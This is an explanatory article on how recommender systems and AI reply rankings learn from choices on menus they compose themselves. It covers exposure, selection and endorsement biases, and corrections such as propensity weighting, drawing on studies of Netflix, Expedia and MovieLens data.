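# Feedback loops when an AI system composes the options and learns from the choices

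## The loop and the three ways a menu shapes a choice

A recommender system is software that selects, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse, a few items to show a particular person. Shops, music services and video platforms use such systems, and search engines do a similar job when they rank pages. Most recommender systems record what people clicked, bought or watched, and learn from that record what to show next. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) surveys more than 180 papers on what goes wrong with this approach. Much of this happens because the record is observational rather than experimental. People reacted to what the system showed them, which it had chosen using its earlier predictions about them.

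### The loop in a film service

A film service might show each subscriber three titles every evening. It starts with an estimate, a score for how much the subscriber would like each film, and shows the three films with the highest scores. The set of options shown on one occasion, with their order and labels, is called a menu. The subscriber makes a choice, and the service logs the menu and the choice. Overnight it retrains on the log to get a new estimate, which it uses to produce the next day's menu. A composed menu is one that a system selects or writes using its own estimate of what the person wants.

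*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models an online shop, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) express the same steps mathematically. One function scores every combination of user, item and time, and a second returns the *k* highest-scoring items. Both models also let people choose on their own from items they already know about, so the log can include choices that never appeared on a menu, such as a film a friend mentioned. This is presumably rare on a service where most people choose something from the first screen.

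Other products run the same loop with a different menu. A search engine shows a ranked list and logs the click. An AI assistant sometimes shows two draft replies side by side and asks the user which is better, having both written and selected the options. A code editor that offers to complete a line shows a menu of one, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing.

### From picks to tastes: the logit model

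To turn picks into scores the service needs an assumption about how tastes produce picks. Economists begin with utility, a number for how much a person values an option. In the random utility model that McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed, each option has an average utility plus a random part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person takes whichever option comes out highest. If the random parts are independent and follow one particular distribution, the result is the logit model, in which an option's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its average utility:

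P(A) = exp(u_A) / [exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)]

Say a heist film has utility 1 for some subscriber and a documentary has utility 0. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so she picks the heist film with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. To learn from her choices, the service runs the formula backwards. If she took the heist film on 73 evenings out of 100, it computes the logarithm of 73/27 and gets a difference in utility of about 1. It can't recover the utilities themselves, because utilities of 5 and 4 would give the same probabilities.

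If the service adds a second documentary, also with utility 0, the chances become 58%, 21% and 21%. The heist film's share falls, but its odds against the first documentary are still 2.72 to 1. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. The assumption is convenient because the service can then pool picks from thousands of different menus into one set of scores.

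It is also false in some ordinary cases. In McFadden's example, people choosing between a bicycle and a pony are indifferent on average. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, people who wanted a pony still want one, so the pony should keep half the picks and each bicycle should get a quarter. The logit model instead predicts a third for each option. It will make the same error when a menu has two near-identical heist films and one documentary.

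### Exposure

People can pick only from the options they are shown, and in practice only from those they notice. The exposure effect is the increase in picks an option gets because the system showed it and the person saw it. Chen and colleagues point out that when a user doesn't pick an item, either it doesn't interest them or they never knew it was there, and the log usually looks the same in both cases.

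In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) split a click on a search result into two events. The user has to look at the result and then find it relevant, and the probability of looking falls further down the list. A program that treats every unclicked result as a rejection will underrate good pages that appear low on the list, because fewer users look at them.

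The error here is that items people did not see get scores that are too low. A logit model avoids the crudest version of this error because it compares each pick only with the other options on the same menu, but it still has no data on a film that never appeared on a menu. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that recommenders in general receive feedback only on the items they recommend. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simplified example in which an item goes into the top recommendations if its predicted score is above 0.5, and the score depends on how often the user clicked on such recommendations before. Under a rule like that, an item whose score falls below 0.5 also loses most of its chances to rise above it again.

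### Selection

Suppose everybody looks carefully at everything on the menu. There is still a problem, because the service fitted the menu to the person.

For simplicity, suppose the menu has only two titles, the heist film and a documentary. The service has 100 crime fans, who take the heist film 80% of the time, and 100 other subscribers, who take it 20% of the time, so the two films are tied across the whole membership. The service can roughly identify the crime fans, and it shows this pair to 90 of them and to only 10 of the others. The log then holds 72 + 2 = 74 picks of the heist film and 26 of the documentary. From this log, a logit model with one utility per film estimates the heist film's lead in utility at about 1.05 instead of zero.

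Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) named this error choice set confounding in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. They showed that pooled picks are guaranteed to match the population's average behaviour if menus do not depend on the chooser or if all choosers have the same preferences. If neither condition holds, the two may differ. Personalized services deliberately tailor menus to the chooser, which breaks the first condition, and people's tastes differ enough to break the second. Exposure makes a program underestimate the appeal of options people did not see, while selection makes it generalize from an audience that the service picked for being favourable.

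### Information

The remaining channel works inside the person's head. Being offered something can tell her something about it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Adding cocaine to the menu has reversed the ranking of tea and going home, which the independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out. But nothing is wrong with the visitor's reasoning, because the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values.

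A chooser can learn about an option from its presence on a menu when whoever composed the menu knows something she doesn't. Suppose a film service has a catalogue of 1,000 films, of which 200 would suit a certain subscriber. In one week it shows her ten, and six of those suit her. Before seeing the menu, her best guess for a title she has never heard of is a 20% chance that it will suit her. If the title is on the menu, she should raise that estimate to 60%. If the service had picked the ten films at random, about two would have suited her, and her estimate should have stayed at 20%.

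It is hard to see how a useful recommender could avoid this. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, divide the utility of an item into a part the user knows and a part the user does not, and remark that if the unknown part were zero, recommendations would have no use. But the unknown part is also what gives the user a reason to treat a recommendation as evidence. (Their simulated users don't draw the inference. They weigh the part they know by the item's rank and leave it there.)

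Shoppers seem to reason along these lines with no algorithm involved. People often favour the middle one of three products, and Emir Kamenica argued in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) that this apparent bias can be rational, because the range on offer carries information about the products. In the argument, as quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a buyer who knows her tastes are middling, but not which product is best for her, can learn something from what is on sale. Kamenica adds that firms respond to such buyers when they decide what to stock, so the reliability of the inference depends on the seller's motives. *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, which reports an earlier experiment, estimated that this sort of reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the average influence of the surrounding options for the products it used.

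The endorsement effect is the extra pull an option gains because the person takes its being offered, ranked high or labelled as a sign that it is good. Search researchers call the part that comes from a high rank trust bias. In the logit model, the effect looks like an addition to utility. If a subscriber likes two films equally and a "top pick for you" label adds 0.5 to the utility of one, she picks that film 62% of the time, and a program that attributes her picks to preference alone records a preference of 0.5 that she does not have. The service applied the label because it had already scored the film highly, so it is partly learning from its own score. Chen and colleagues note that screen position has two effects at once: people see the top item more often, and they also overrate it because they trust the system. A click on the top item does not show how much each effect contributed.

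### Weighting picks by their propensity

Statisticians have a standard repair for uneven exposure and selection, which they borrowed from survey sampling and medical studies. The propensity is the probability that the system showed a given menu, or that a person saw a given option. Propensity weighting counts each logged choice in inverse proportion to it. In the example of the heist film, the crime fans had a 0.9 chance of getting the pair and the others had a 0.1 chance:

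| | Saw the pair | Picked heist film | Picked documentary | Each pick counts as | Weighted picks (heist / documentary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crime fans | 90 | 72 | 18 | 1.11 | 80 / 20 |
| 100 others | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 / 80 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 26 | | 100 / 100 |

This weighting restores the tie. Joachims and colleagues weight search clicks the same way. If only a quarter of users look as far down as a given rank, each click there counts as four.

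Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested the method on film ratings for which they knew every true score. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with probabilities that imitated real rating habits, and then judged two flawed sets of predictions. One set turned some one-star films into fives and was off by 0.102 stars on average; the other turned some four-star films into fives and was off by 0.026. An ordinary average over the visible ratings put the errors at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked much better. This happened because people seldom rate films they dislike, so few of the errors on one-star films were visible. The weighted averages, 0.102 and 0.026, matched the true errors.

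The repair works only if every propensity is above zero, and a service that always shows its top three gives everything else a propensity of zero. Joachims and colleagues can work with a fixed ranking because how far down people look varies by chance, but their method can't correct for a page missing from the list. Tomlinson and colleagues add that the analyst needs the facts about each person that were used to make the menu. The repair also makes estimates less precise. In the table, ten people stand in for a hundred, so if three of them instead of two had picked the heist film, its estimated share would have gone from 50% to 55%.

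These weights don't correct for endorsement, because they only change how heavily a pick counts. If some of the 74 subscribers chose the heist film because they read the menu as advice, their picks are still in the total, and some are now multiplied by ten.

### A wrong estimate or a changed taste

Suppose eight of a subscriber's last ten picks were crime films, up from five in ten a year ago. The service may have drifted into showing her more crime films, in more prominent places, while her tastes stayed the same. Then its higher score for crime is a mistake, and she would go back to five in ten if the menu gave crime and other films equal prominence and she had no reason to read it as advice. Or a year of watching crime films may have made her like them more, in which case she would pick eight on that menu too and the higher score is correct. One can still object to how the service changed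 her tastes, but better statistics would not resolve that objection.

An awkward case falls in between. She tried a Korean thriller because it was on the menu and found that she enjoyed it. Perhaps she always would have, and has only learned this about herself. In Chaney and colleagues' terms, some of the utility that was unknown to her has become known. Her future picks will change permanently, though what she can enjoy may not have changed at all.

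The literature does not always distinguish between these. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* adopts a classification by Pagan and colleagues that does. In one type of loop, a model retrains on items it has already classed as relevant, and in another, the individual loop, the system's decisions act on the person. The review concentrates on the retraining type. Chen and colleagues write that recommendation updates people's interests and behaviour together. Chaney and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed in their simulations of repeated retraining, so a change of taste cannot explain any shift in behaviour.

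## Menus fitted to the chooser distort the estimated preferences

Choice set confounding gave the heist film a lead in the log that it did not have across the whole membership. Tomlinson and colleagues derive their two conditions for avoiding this error from a simple comparison. Let P(i | a, M) be the chance that person *a* picks option *i* from menu *M*. There are two ways to average it over people:

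share in the log = Σ P(i | a, M) × P(a | M)

average preference = Σ P(i | a, M) × P(a)

Both sums run over the population, but the first weights people by how common they are among those who got menu *M*, and the second by how common they are overall. If menus don't depend on the chooser, P(a | M) equals P(a) and the two averages are equal. They are also equal if everyone has the same preferences, since it then makes no difference who got the menu. Assigning menus at random would meet the first condition and so remove the distortion directly.

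### A fish that nobody wants

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with people choosing a pet. Cat people pick a cat three times out of four and a dog otherwise, and dog people do the reverse. Nobody ever picks a fish. A quarter of the population are cat people. Three quarters of them see a menu of cat and dog, and the rest see cat, dog and fish. For dog people these proportions are the other way round. With 1,600 people, the log comes out like this:

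| | Saw cat and dog | Picked dog | Saw cat, dog and fish | Picked dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cat people | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,200 dog people | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| All | 600 | 300 (1/2) | 1,000 | 700 (7/10) |

If all 1,600 had seen the same menu, 1,000 (5/8) would have picked the dog, whether or not the menu included the fish. The dog's share in the log is too low for one menu and too high for the other.

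The dog's share rises when the fish is on the menu because the people who saw the fish were mostly dog people. The fish didn't make the dog more attractive to any individual. A cat person, for example, picks the dog a quarter of the time on either menu. But the rise could also be mistaken for what psychologists call a context effect. They have documented real cases, such as an inferior option making a similar, better one look good.

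An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the mistake. The held-out picks come from the same fitted menus, so a model with a term for the fish predicts them better than a model without one. But a pet shop that acted on the estimate by putting a fish on every menu to sell more dogs would expect dogs to have a 70% share and get 62.5%.

*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) describes a fairly natural way for fitted menus to distort estimated preferences. A delivery platform has a popular sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, and half the customers prefer each. An expensive second sushi restaurant then joins. The platform has no order history for it, so it shows the newcomer to 90% of the sushi lovers and only 10% of the pizza lovers. Nobody orders from it. In the log, the first sushi restaurant takes 10% of orders when the newcomer isn't shown and 90% when it is,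 although its true share is 50% in both cases.

### Fitted menus can imitate any behaviour

The distortion has no upper limit. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that if people's menus depend on who they are, they can produce any pattern of choice shares, even when each person obeys the logit model. The proof gives each possible menu its own type of person, who sees only that menu and whose utilities produce the desired shares for it. With three options there are seven possible menus, so seven types are enough. Wang proved a parallel result for people who have fixed rankings and always choose their favourite.

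The theorem shows that an analyst who has only menus and picks, and no information about the choosers, cannot establish from the choice shares that anyone has a context effect, however strange the shares look. It does not predict how large the error will be, because no real service sorts people as cleanly as in the theorem.

The models have the same ambiguity. In one popular model of context effects, each option on the menu raises or lowers the utility of the others. Tomlinson and colleagues derived essentially the same formula from a logit model with no context effects by treating the menu as a set of facts about the person, such as "someone who was offered a fish". The two interpretations fit the log equally well but lead to different predictions about what will happen if the service changes the menu.

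### Weighting the menus or controlling for traits

If the analyst does know something about the choosers, there are two standard corrections, and both work on the pet example.

The first is propensity weighting, as in the film example. Each pick from the menu of cat and dog counts as 4/3 if a cat person made it and as 4 if a dog person did. The dog then gets 75 × 4/3 + 225 × 4 = 1,000 of the 1,600 weighted picks, which is the correct share of 5/8. The weights swap for the menu with the fish, and the answer is the same.

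Weighting requires propensities above zero and a record of the traits that shaped the menu. Tomlinson and colleagues call the second requirement choice set ignorability. Weighting recovers the population's average preference, but not any individual's preferences.

The analyst can instead leave the picks unweighted and include the traits in the utilities, which statisticians call a regression control. Using separate utilities for cat people and dog people removes the fish effect, since neither group behaves differently when the fish is there. This method assumes that the recorded traits capture everything about the person that affects the pick (preference ignorability) and that the choice model has the right form. If both assumptions hold, the analyst gets correct predictions for individuals as well as averages.

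So weighting requires an account of how the menu came about, and a control requires an account of the chooser's tastes. The first is probably easier to supply when a program composed the menu, because the program had a finite list of inputs. It is much harder when shoppers assembled the menu themselves by clicking around a site, since age and gender won't explain where they clicked. An analyst can also combine the two corrections so that only one of the accounts has to be right, but the estimates will be noisier, and neither correction removes the endorsement effect.

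Tomlinson and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated choices among 20 items, where they could check the answers. A quarter of the menus were random, and the rest favoured items the chooser liked. As they made this bias stronger, an ordinary logit model got better at predicting picks from the biased menus and worse at predicting picks from random ones. Weighting improved its predictions for random menus. A model with the right form and the relevant traits did well without weighting.

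### San Francisco travellers

Two surveys of San Francisco residents, one about travel to work and one about shopping trips, have long served as test data for models of context effects. In the commuting survey, 1,661 people could drive alone, share a car with one other person, share with more than one, or take public transport, and 72% drove alone. Another 829 had these options and could also cycle, and 83% of them drove alone. The option of cycling is unlikely to have made people drive, so the two groups probably differed in other ways that affected their choices.

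Tomlinson and colleagues fitted models with and without context effects, and with and without the travellers' traits. They compared them by log-likelihood, a score that rises as a model assigns higher probability to the picks people actually made. This is how much the score rose when they added context effects:

| Data | Traits left out | Traits included |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, travel to work | 85 | 20 (p = 0.08) |
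| San Francisco, shopping | 96 | 29 (p = 0.36) |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 |

The context effects in both San Francisco surveys are highly significant when the model omits choosers' traits, with p-values below one in ten billion, but they no longer pass the usual threshold when it includes them. This is what one would expect if most of the apparent effect came from who had which menu. There could still be a small real effect among commuters, since a p-value of 0.08 does not rule one out.

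The researchers who prepared the data from these surveys worked out each person's options from the survey answers, rather than showing respondents a menu. The researchers listed walking if the trip was under four miles, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. Distance and car ownership also affect how people like to travel, so the menus were linked to preferences. This confounding was strong enough to mislead a line of research, even though no recommender was involved.

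### Hotel searches on Expedia

The travel site Expedia released a set of searches in which the menu is the list of hotels on the results page and the pick is the booking. Controlling for the traits barely changed the estimated context effects, as the last row of the table shows. The context effects may be real, or the control may have failed because the recorded traits, such as the number of children in the party and the length of the stay, are poor measures of taste in hotels.

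The searcher's traits are more useful for explaining which hotels Expedia listed, so Tomlinson and colleagues turned to weighting. They could not estimate a propensity for every possible menu, because a catalogue of 7,000 items allows about 57 billion different menus of three. They modelled each menu's average features, such as price and star rating, and assumed that these averages follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the searcher's traits.

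With these weights, the estimated dislike of high prices shrank sharply in all four fitted models. If Expedia has already filtered the list by location and quality, the hotels on it differ mainly in price, and people choose a cheap one. Ignoring the filtering therefore makes price look like travellers' main concern. A random list would include many cheap hotels in poor locations, so location and stars would presumably matter more. Context effects involving price also shrank but did not disappear.

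The Expedia data contain no picks from random lists that could confirm the corrected estimates, but Tomlinson and colleagues offer indirect support. Weighting raised the log-likelihood by more than 52,000, whereas the best and worst of their four unweighted models differ by about 3,500. They take this to mean that bookings are closer to ordinary utility maximization than they appear in the raw log. This comparison may be weak evidence, because weighting changes how much each pick counts, and some of the gain may come from extra weight on menus where the pick is easy to predict.

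### When one kind of person never saw the other menu

If a group had no chance of getting a particular menu, weighting is impossible. A regression control can still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other menus, but that estimate can be badly wrong.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) demonstrated this distortion in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, using people's judgements of AI replies. Developers use such judgements to train a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person will prefer. Users typically judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so they partly determine their own menus. A doctor is more likely than other users to ask specialist questions, which get replies full of jargon, and is also more likely to approve of jargon. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices may then predict that people in general prefer jargon.

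Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. The helpfulness raters had mostly made ordinary requests, and the harmlessness raters had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations and varied how often each goal appeared with its own type of prompt. All their reward models received the rater's goal as an input, which controlled for the relevant trait. When each goal appeared only with its own type of prompt, every model scored just under 55% on the combinations it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the two kinds of prompt became more mixed. A design that discouraged the model from encoding which goal went with which text helped considerably, but did not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

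### Who can supply the propensities

An outside analyst of the Expedia data has to guess which facts about the searcher the program used to compose the list, and how it used them. A service that composes its own menus doesn't have to guess. Its program can act only on the inputs it receives, so if the service stores those inputs, choice set ignorability holds by construction. If the program also makes random draws, the service can record each menu's probability when it shows the menu.

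Many companies do not record these probabilities. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that computing them takes a lot of processing when the catalogue is large, and that programs often draw an item from a distribution without calculating its probability. They propose a method that takes less computation, in which the service logs, for each item it shows, one other item it might have shown and the ratio of the two probabilities. An analyst can then treat each occasion as a small experiment between two items with known odds, even if unrecorded tastes influenced which pair the service considered. With a chatbot, a company can request a second reply that the user never sees and log how probable each reply was, which doubles the computation for the request.

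This recovers the average effect of a feature, such as a friendlier tone, as the system produces it. If friendly replies tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. It does not give a utility for each item.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a study from inside Netflix, gives some idea of how large selection is on a real service. The study fitted a choice model to two million US users and about 7,000 titles. It assumed that the remaining variation in what the recommender showed was as good as random after accounting for the information available to the recommender. A separate experiment randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results, which is decent evidence for the assumption.

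They next compared a typical user who is recommended a title with an average user who is not. The first is more likely to watch it, and they estimate that 51.3% of the gap exists because that user was already more interested in the title. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and the remaining 41.9% is the additional effect it has on the people Netflix chose to target. A naive comparison would therefore make recommendations look about twice as effective as they are. The model uses a single bonus for recommended titles, which covers both noticing a title and taking the recommendation as a sign of quality, so these figures cannot separate the two.

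### What a record of whole menus can fix

All of these methods need a log of what people saw as well as what they picked. Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, tested how much that record helps with real human choices. Participants in an online study each made 40 choices from menus of four educational courses, drawn from a pool of 100. The researchers deliberately showed five of the courses more often on some menus. They then trained recommenders on some participants' picks and examined how this affected the rankings for others.

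When the five courses appeared 3.2 times as often as they should have, most recommenders that learned only from picks ranked them too high, by up to 17 places out of 50. Two methods designed to remove such bias cut the error by about a third. Logit and similar models, which used the full menus, had almost no error. In another test, the five courses appeared equally often but alongside either popular or unpopular courses. This shifted the ordinary recommenders' rankings by 8 to 10 places, and only models that compared all the options on a menu with each other resisted this shift.

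However, the menus in this study did not depend on the participants' tastes, so there was no choice set confounding to correct. The result is good evidence that logging whole menus deals with uneven exposure and uneven competition. It does not show how well the same models would do if the service had chosen which people saw each menu.

Krause and colleagues found no clear difference between the choice models, possibly because their dataset was small. A follow-up with simulated data suggests that the form of the model does matter. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, give an example with two options of utility 3 and 1. The logit and exponomial models both predict that people will pick the better one 88.1% of the time. When a third option with utility 2 is added, the logit model predicts that people will pick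 the weakest option 9.0% of the time, while the exponomial model predicts 5.3%. Anyone who infers utilities from picks with the wrong model will therefore get the wrong utilities.

Their solution is to learn the shape of the random part of utility from the data. In their simulations, this recovered preferences reliably, while models with a fixed shape did so only when the shape was right. The method assumes that the random parts are independent across options. It would therefore predict that McFadden's pony and his two equally attractive bicycles each get a third of the picks, as the logit model does.

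### Working without any traits

An analyst who knows nothing else about the choosers can still learn something from their menus. If a service offers one visitor two romances and another visitor two dramas, it probably had a reason. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped the visitors of an online shop only by the product categories on their menus and fitted a logit model to each group. This described the purchases much better than a standard method that groups visitors by their purchases alone. However, the menu-based method can only make predictions for people who are already in the log.

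Wang uses another piece of information, the number of people who saw each menu, to compute the lowest and highest true share consistent with the log. In the pet example, everybody saw both the cat and the dog, so every pick of one shows that the person preferred it to the other. Counting all 1,600 picks gives exactly 5/8 for the dog on the two-animal menu. For the menu with the fish, the log gives only a range, because some people who never saw the fish might have picked it. The dog's true share there is at least 44%, because 700 of the 1,600 people picked the dog from that menu, and at most 62.5%, because 600 picked the cat from one menu or the other. The logged share of 70% is above that maximum, so the analyst can tell that people who prefer the dog got this menu disproportionately often.

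The bounds are much wider when menus overlap less. In the film example, 100 of the 200 subscribers saw the pair, and 74 of those 100 picked the heist film. If nobody else saw both films, its true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 37% to 87%.

To narrow this to a single number, Wang compares several markets. Suppose the delivery platform uses the same rule in every city, and the rule depends only on what it expects the customer to pick from a menu. In the first city, 5% of all customers see the original two restaurants and pick sushi, and 45% see them and pick pizza. In a second city with more sushi lovers, these figures are 8% and 18%. Let *x* and *y* be the inverse of the probability that a sushi lover and a pizza lover, respectively, see this menu. Scaling up the logged picks has to account for the whole population of each city:

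0.05x + 0.45y = 1

0.08x + 0.18y = 1

The solution is x = 10 and y = 1.11, so sushi lovers saw the menu with probability 0.1 and pizza lovers with probability 0.9. Multiplying the observed picks by these values gives a sushi share of 50% in the first city and 80% in the second. For a menu with more options, the calculation needs at least as many cities as options, and the cities' tastes must differ enough. It fails if the platform runs different experiments in different places. It also assumes a fixed rule, but most recommenders revise theirs as new picks arrive. Wang leaves that case to future work.

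## Users take an offered option as a recommendation

The Netflix study could not separate noticing a title from taking its recommendation as a sign of quality. Separating the two requires some options that people notice but nobody has recommended. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) set up this comparison on MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Members rate films they have seen, and the site predicts how they would rate others. It doesn't stream or sell films, so it has no obvious reason to steer members towards a particular title.

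### Recommending a film and merely showing it

The MovieLens home page opens with a row of eight "top picks", each with a poster, a title and the rating the site predicts the member would give. For each participant, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the ranking into consecutive groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a recommendation set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a control set. This gave each participant three sets of 250 films, closely matched on predicted ratings. During the experiment, only films from the recommendation set could become top picks.

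Participants saw the exposure-only films in a survey that the site showed before the home page on each day they visited. It asked about ten films and showed each one's title and poster, but no predicted rating or link to further information. If a participant hadn't seen a film, she stated the rating she expected to give it and how certain she was. The survey also included films from the recommendation set, but never control films. Two films from the recommendation set and two from the exposure-only set appeared again in the next survey. Of these four, only the two from the recommendation set had been on the home page in between, so the researchers could attribute any difference in how beliefs changed to the recommendation.

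The experiment ran from the end of March to the end of October 2021, and the researchers tracked participants for about six months. They invited 4,572 active members, of whom 1,452 joined. The main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for a week or more.

Since MovieLens doesn't show films, the researchers had to infer what people watched. One measure counted any new rating as a viewing. A stricter one required evidence that the viewing was recent, such as an earlier survey answer saying the participant hadn't seen the film. The table gives the percentage of films that participants watched:

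| Films compared | Measure | Control | Exposure-only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Any rating | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All 750 | Stricter | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Groups of three with at least one film surveyed or recommended | Any rating | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Groups of three with at least one film surveyed or recommended | Stricter | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Only films chosen for the survey | Any rating | – | 1.7 | 2.9 |
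| Only films chosen for the survey | Stricter | – | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Aridor and colleagues prefer the fourth row. Exposure alone added 0.2 percentage points to a viewing rate of 1.2%, and recommendation added a further 1.8. (Their introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control group, but in the regression it comes on top of exposure.)

The share of the gain that comes from exposure varies widely between rows. In the third row, exposure adds 1.1 points, nearly as much as recommendation. The survey probably inflated that figure by prompting people to rate films they had watched years earlier, which is a good reason to use the stricter measure. But the fourth row has the opposite problem, because it includes a group of three if the site surveyed or recommended any film in it, so some of the exposure-only films never appeared in a survey. The last row avoids this by comparing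 only films that the researchers selected for the survey. There, recommendation raised viewing from 1.5% to 2.7%, an 80% increase, though smaller than the headline result.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the endorsement effect. An exposure-only film appeared briefly in a questionnaire. A recommended film also appeared on the home page, with a predicted rating and a link to its details, and stayed there until the participant completed another survey. The extra viewing could come from the site's advice, the predicted rating, what people read after clicking, or seeing the poster more often. The experiment does show that noticing a film once, without a recommendation, increases viewing much less than seeing it among the top picks.

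### Small changes in belief

The survey answers are a more direct test. If people learn from a recommendation, their expectations should move towards the site's prediction and they should become more certain.

The answers look reliable enough for this purpose. On average, expected ratings matched the ratings people gave after viewing, and the errors were larger when people had said they were less certain. The answers also correlated with what people watched. Among exposure-only films, people were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star in their expected rating, and about 3 points less likely when they gave the least certain answer rather than the most certain.

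On average, however, recommendations had no detectable effect on expected ratings or certainty. Aridor and colleagues found an effect only when they allowed it to vary with how certain participants were initially. For the least certain participants, a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction and lowered uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For participants who were fully certain, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

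These changes are too small to account for the extra viewing. If the link between beliefs and watching were causal, the changes would raise the chance of watching by about 0.1 percentage points even for the least certain people. The measured gain was at least 1.2 points on the stricter measure for films in the survey. One explanation is that people persuaded by a recommendation had already watched the film, so they never reported a second expectation. Aridor and colleagues note that this makes their test conservative. If a recommendation completely changed the mind of one person in eighty and left the others unmoved, it would produce the observed rise in viewing, but that person would be missing from the data on beliefs.

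Another explanation is that part of the gain doesn't come from learning, and the pattern of viewing gives this some support. For a film that someone expected to give 3.5 stars, the fitted model implies that a recommendation added nearly 3 percentage points to the chance that she watched it if she was sure of that expectation, and less than half a point if she was as unsure as possible. So recommendations increased viewing most where they changed beliefs least. This is partly arithmetic, because people watch films they are sure about more often even without a recommendation, and the same addition to utility produces more percentage points when the starting rate is higher. But reminding people about films they already wanted to see would produce the same pattern.

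People also learned by looking films up. Recommending a film raised the chance that a participant visited its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Including a film in the survey had no effect on visits, partly because the survey had no link to click. People who visited the page ended up about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction, but they had chosen to visit, so some may have already begun to think better of the film.

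A service that learns from users' choices would benefit from recording these visits too, because someone who watched the trailer before choosing a film was probably relying less on the site's prediction than someone who chose it straight from the top row.

Watching a film also reduced participants' uncertainty about similar films, but the researchers found no such effect for films the site had only recommended. If people are more willing to watch films they feel more certain about, a menu that gets someone to watch one crime film also makes her more likely to watch others later, even if the service doesn't retrain its system.

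The researchers have since revised the paper and retitled it *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). In the new abstract, they still conclude that information matters more than bringing films to people's attention. They add that it matters particularly for less experienced consumers, which fits the earlier finding about uncertainty. The abstract gives no new effect sizes, and the figures above are from the 2022 version.

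### How much the advice is worth

People's beliefs may change only slightly because they already know more than the site does about whether they will like a film, rather than because they undervalue its advice.

From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its home page how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of about 3 million prompts. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) released the answers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* and warned that the respondents were not representative and that the answers covered only part of the catalogue.

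*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these expectations with the ratings members gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Members were off by 0.61 stars on average, and the best recommender by 0.72. Combining members' expectations with all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared error by 26%, so members had information about specific films that the rating records lacked.

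This makes it reasonable for a member to give the predicted rating little weight, especially for a film she already has a view on. Among films in a member's top hundred, MovieLens put pairs in the right order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for members' own expectations. A film's place in the top hundred may well help her compare it with the rest of the catalogue, but a slightly higher predicted rating is almost no help in judging which of two films in the top hundred she will prefer.

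This comparison is limited because only 551 of about 26,000 expectations led to a usable rating, and people mostly rate films they chose to watch. The stronger programs were also about as good as members at ranking a member's own films. On old films with many ratings, they did as well as members or better. People might therefore be right to follow a well-trained recommender when choosing among such films.

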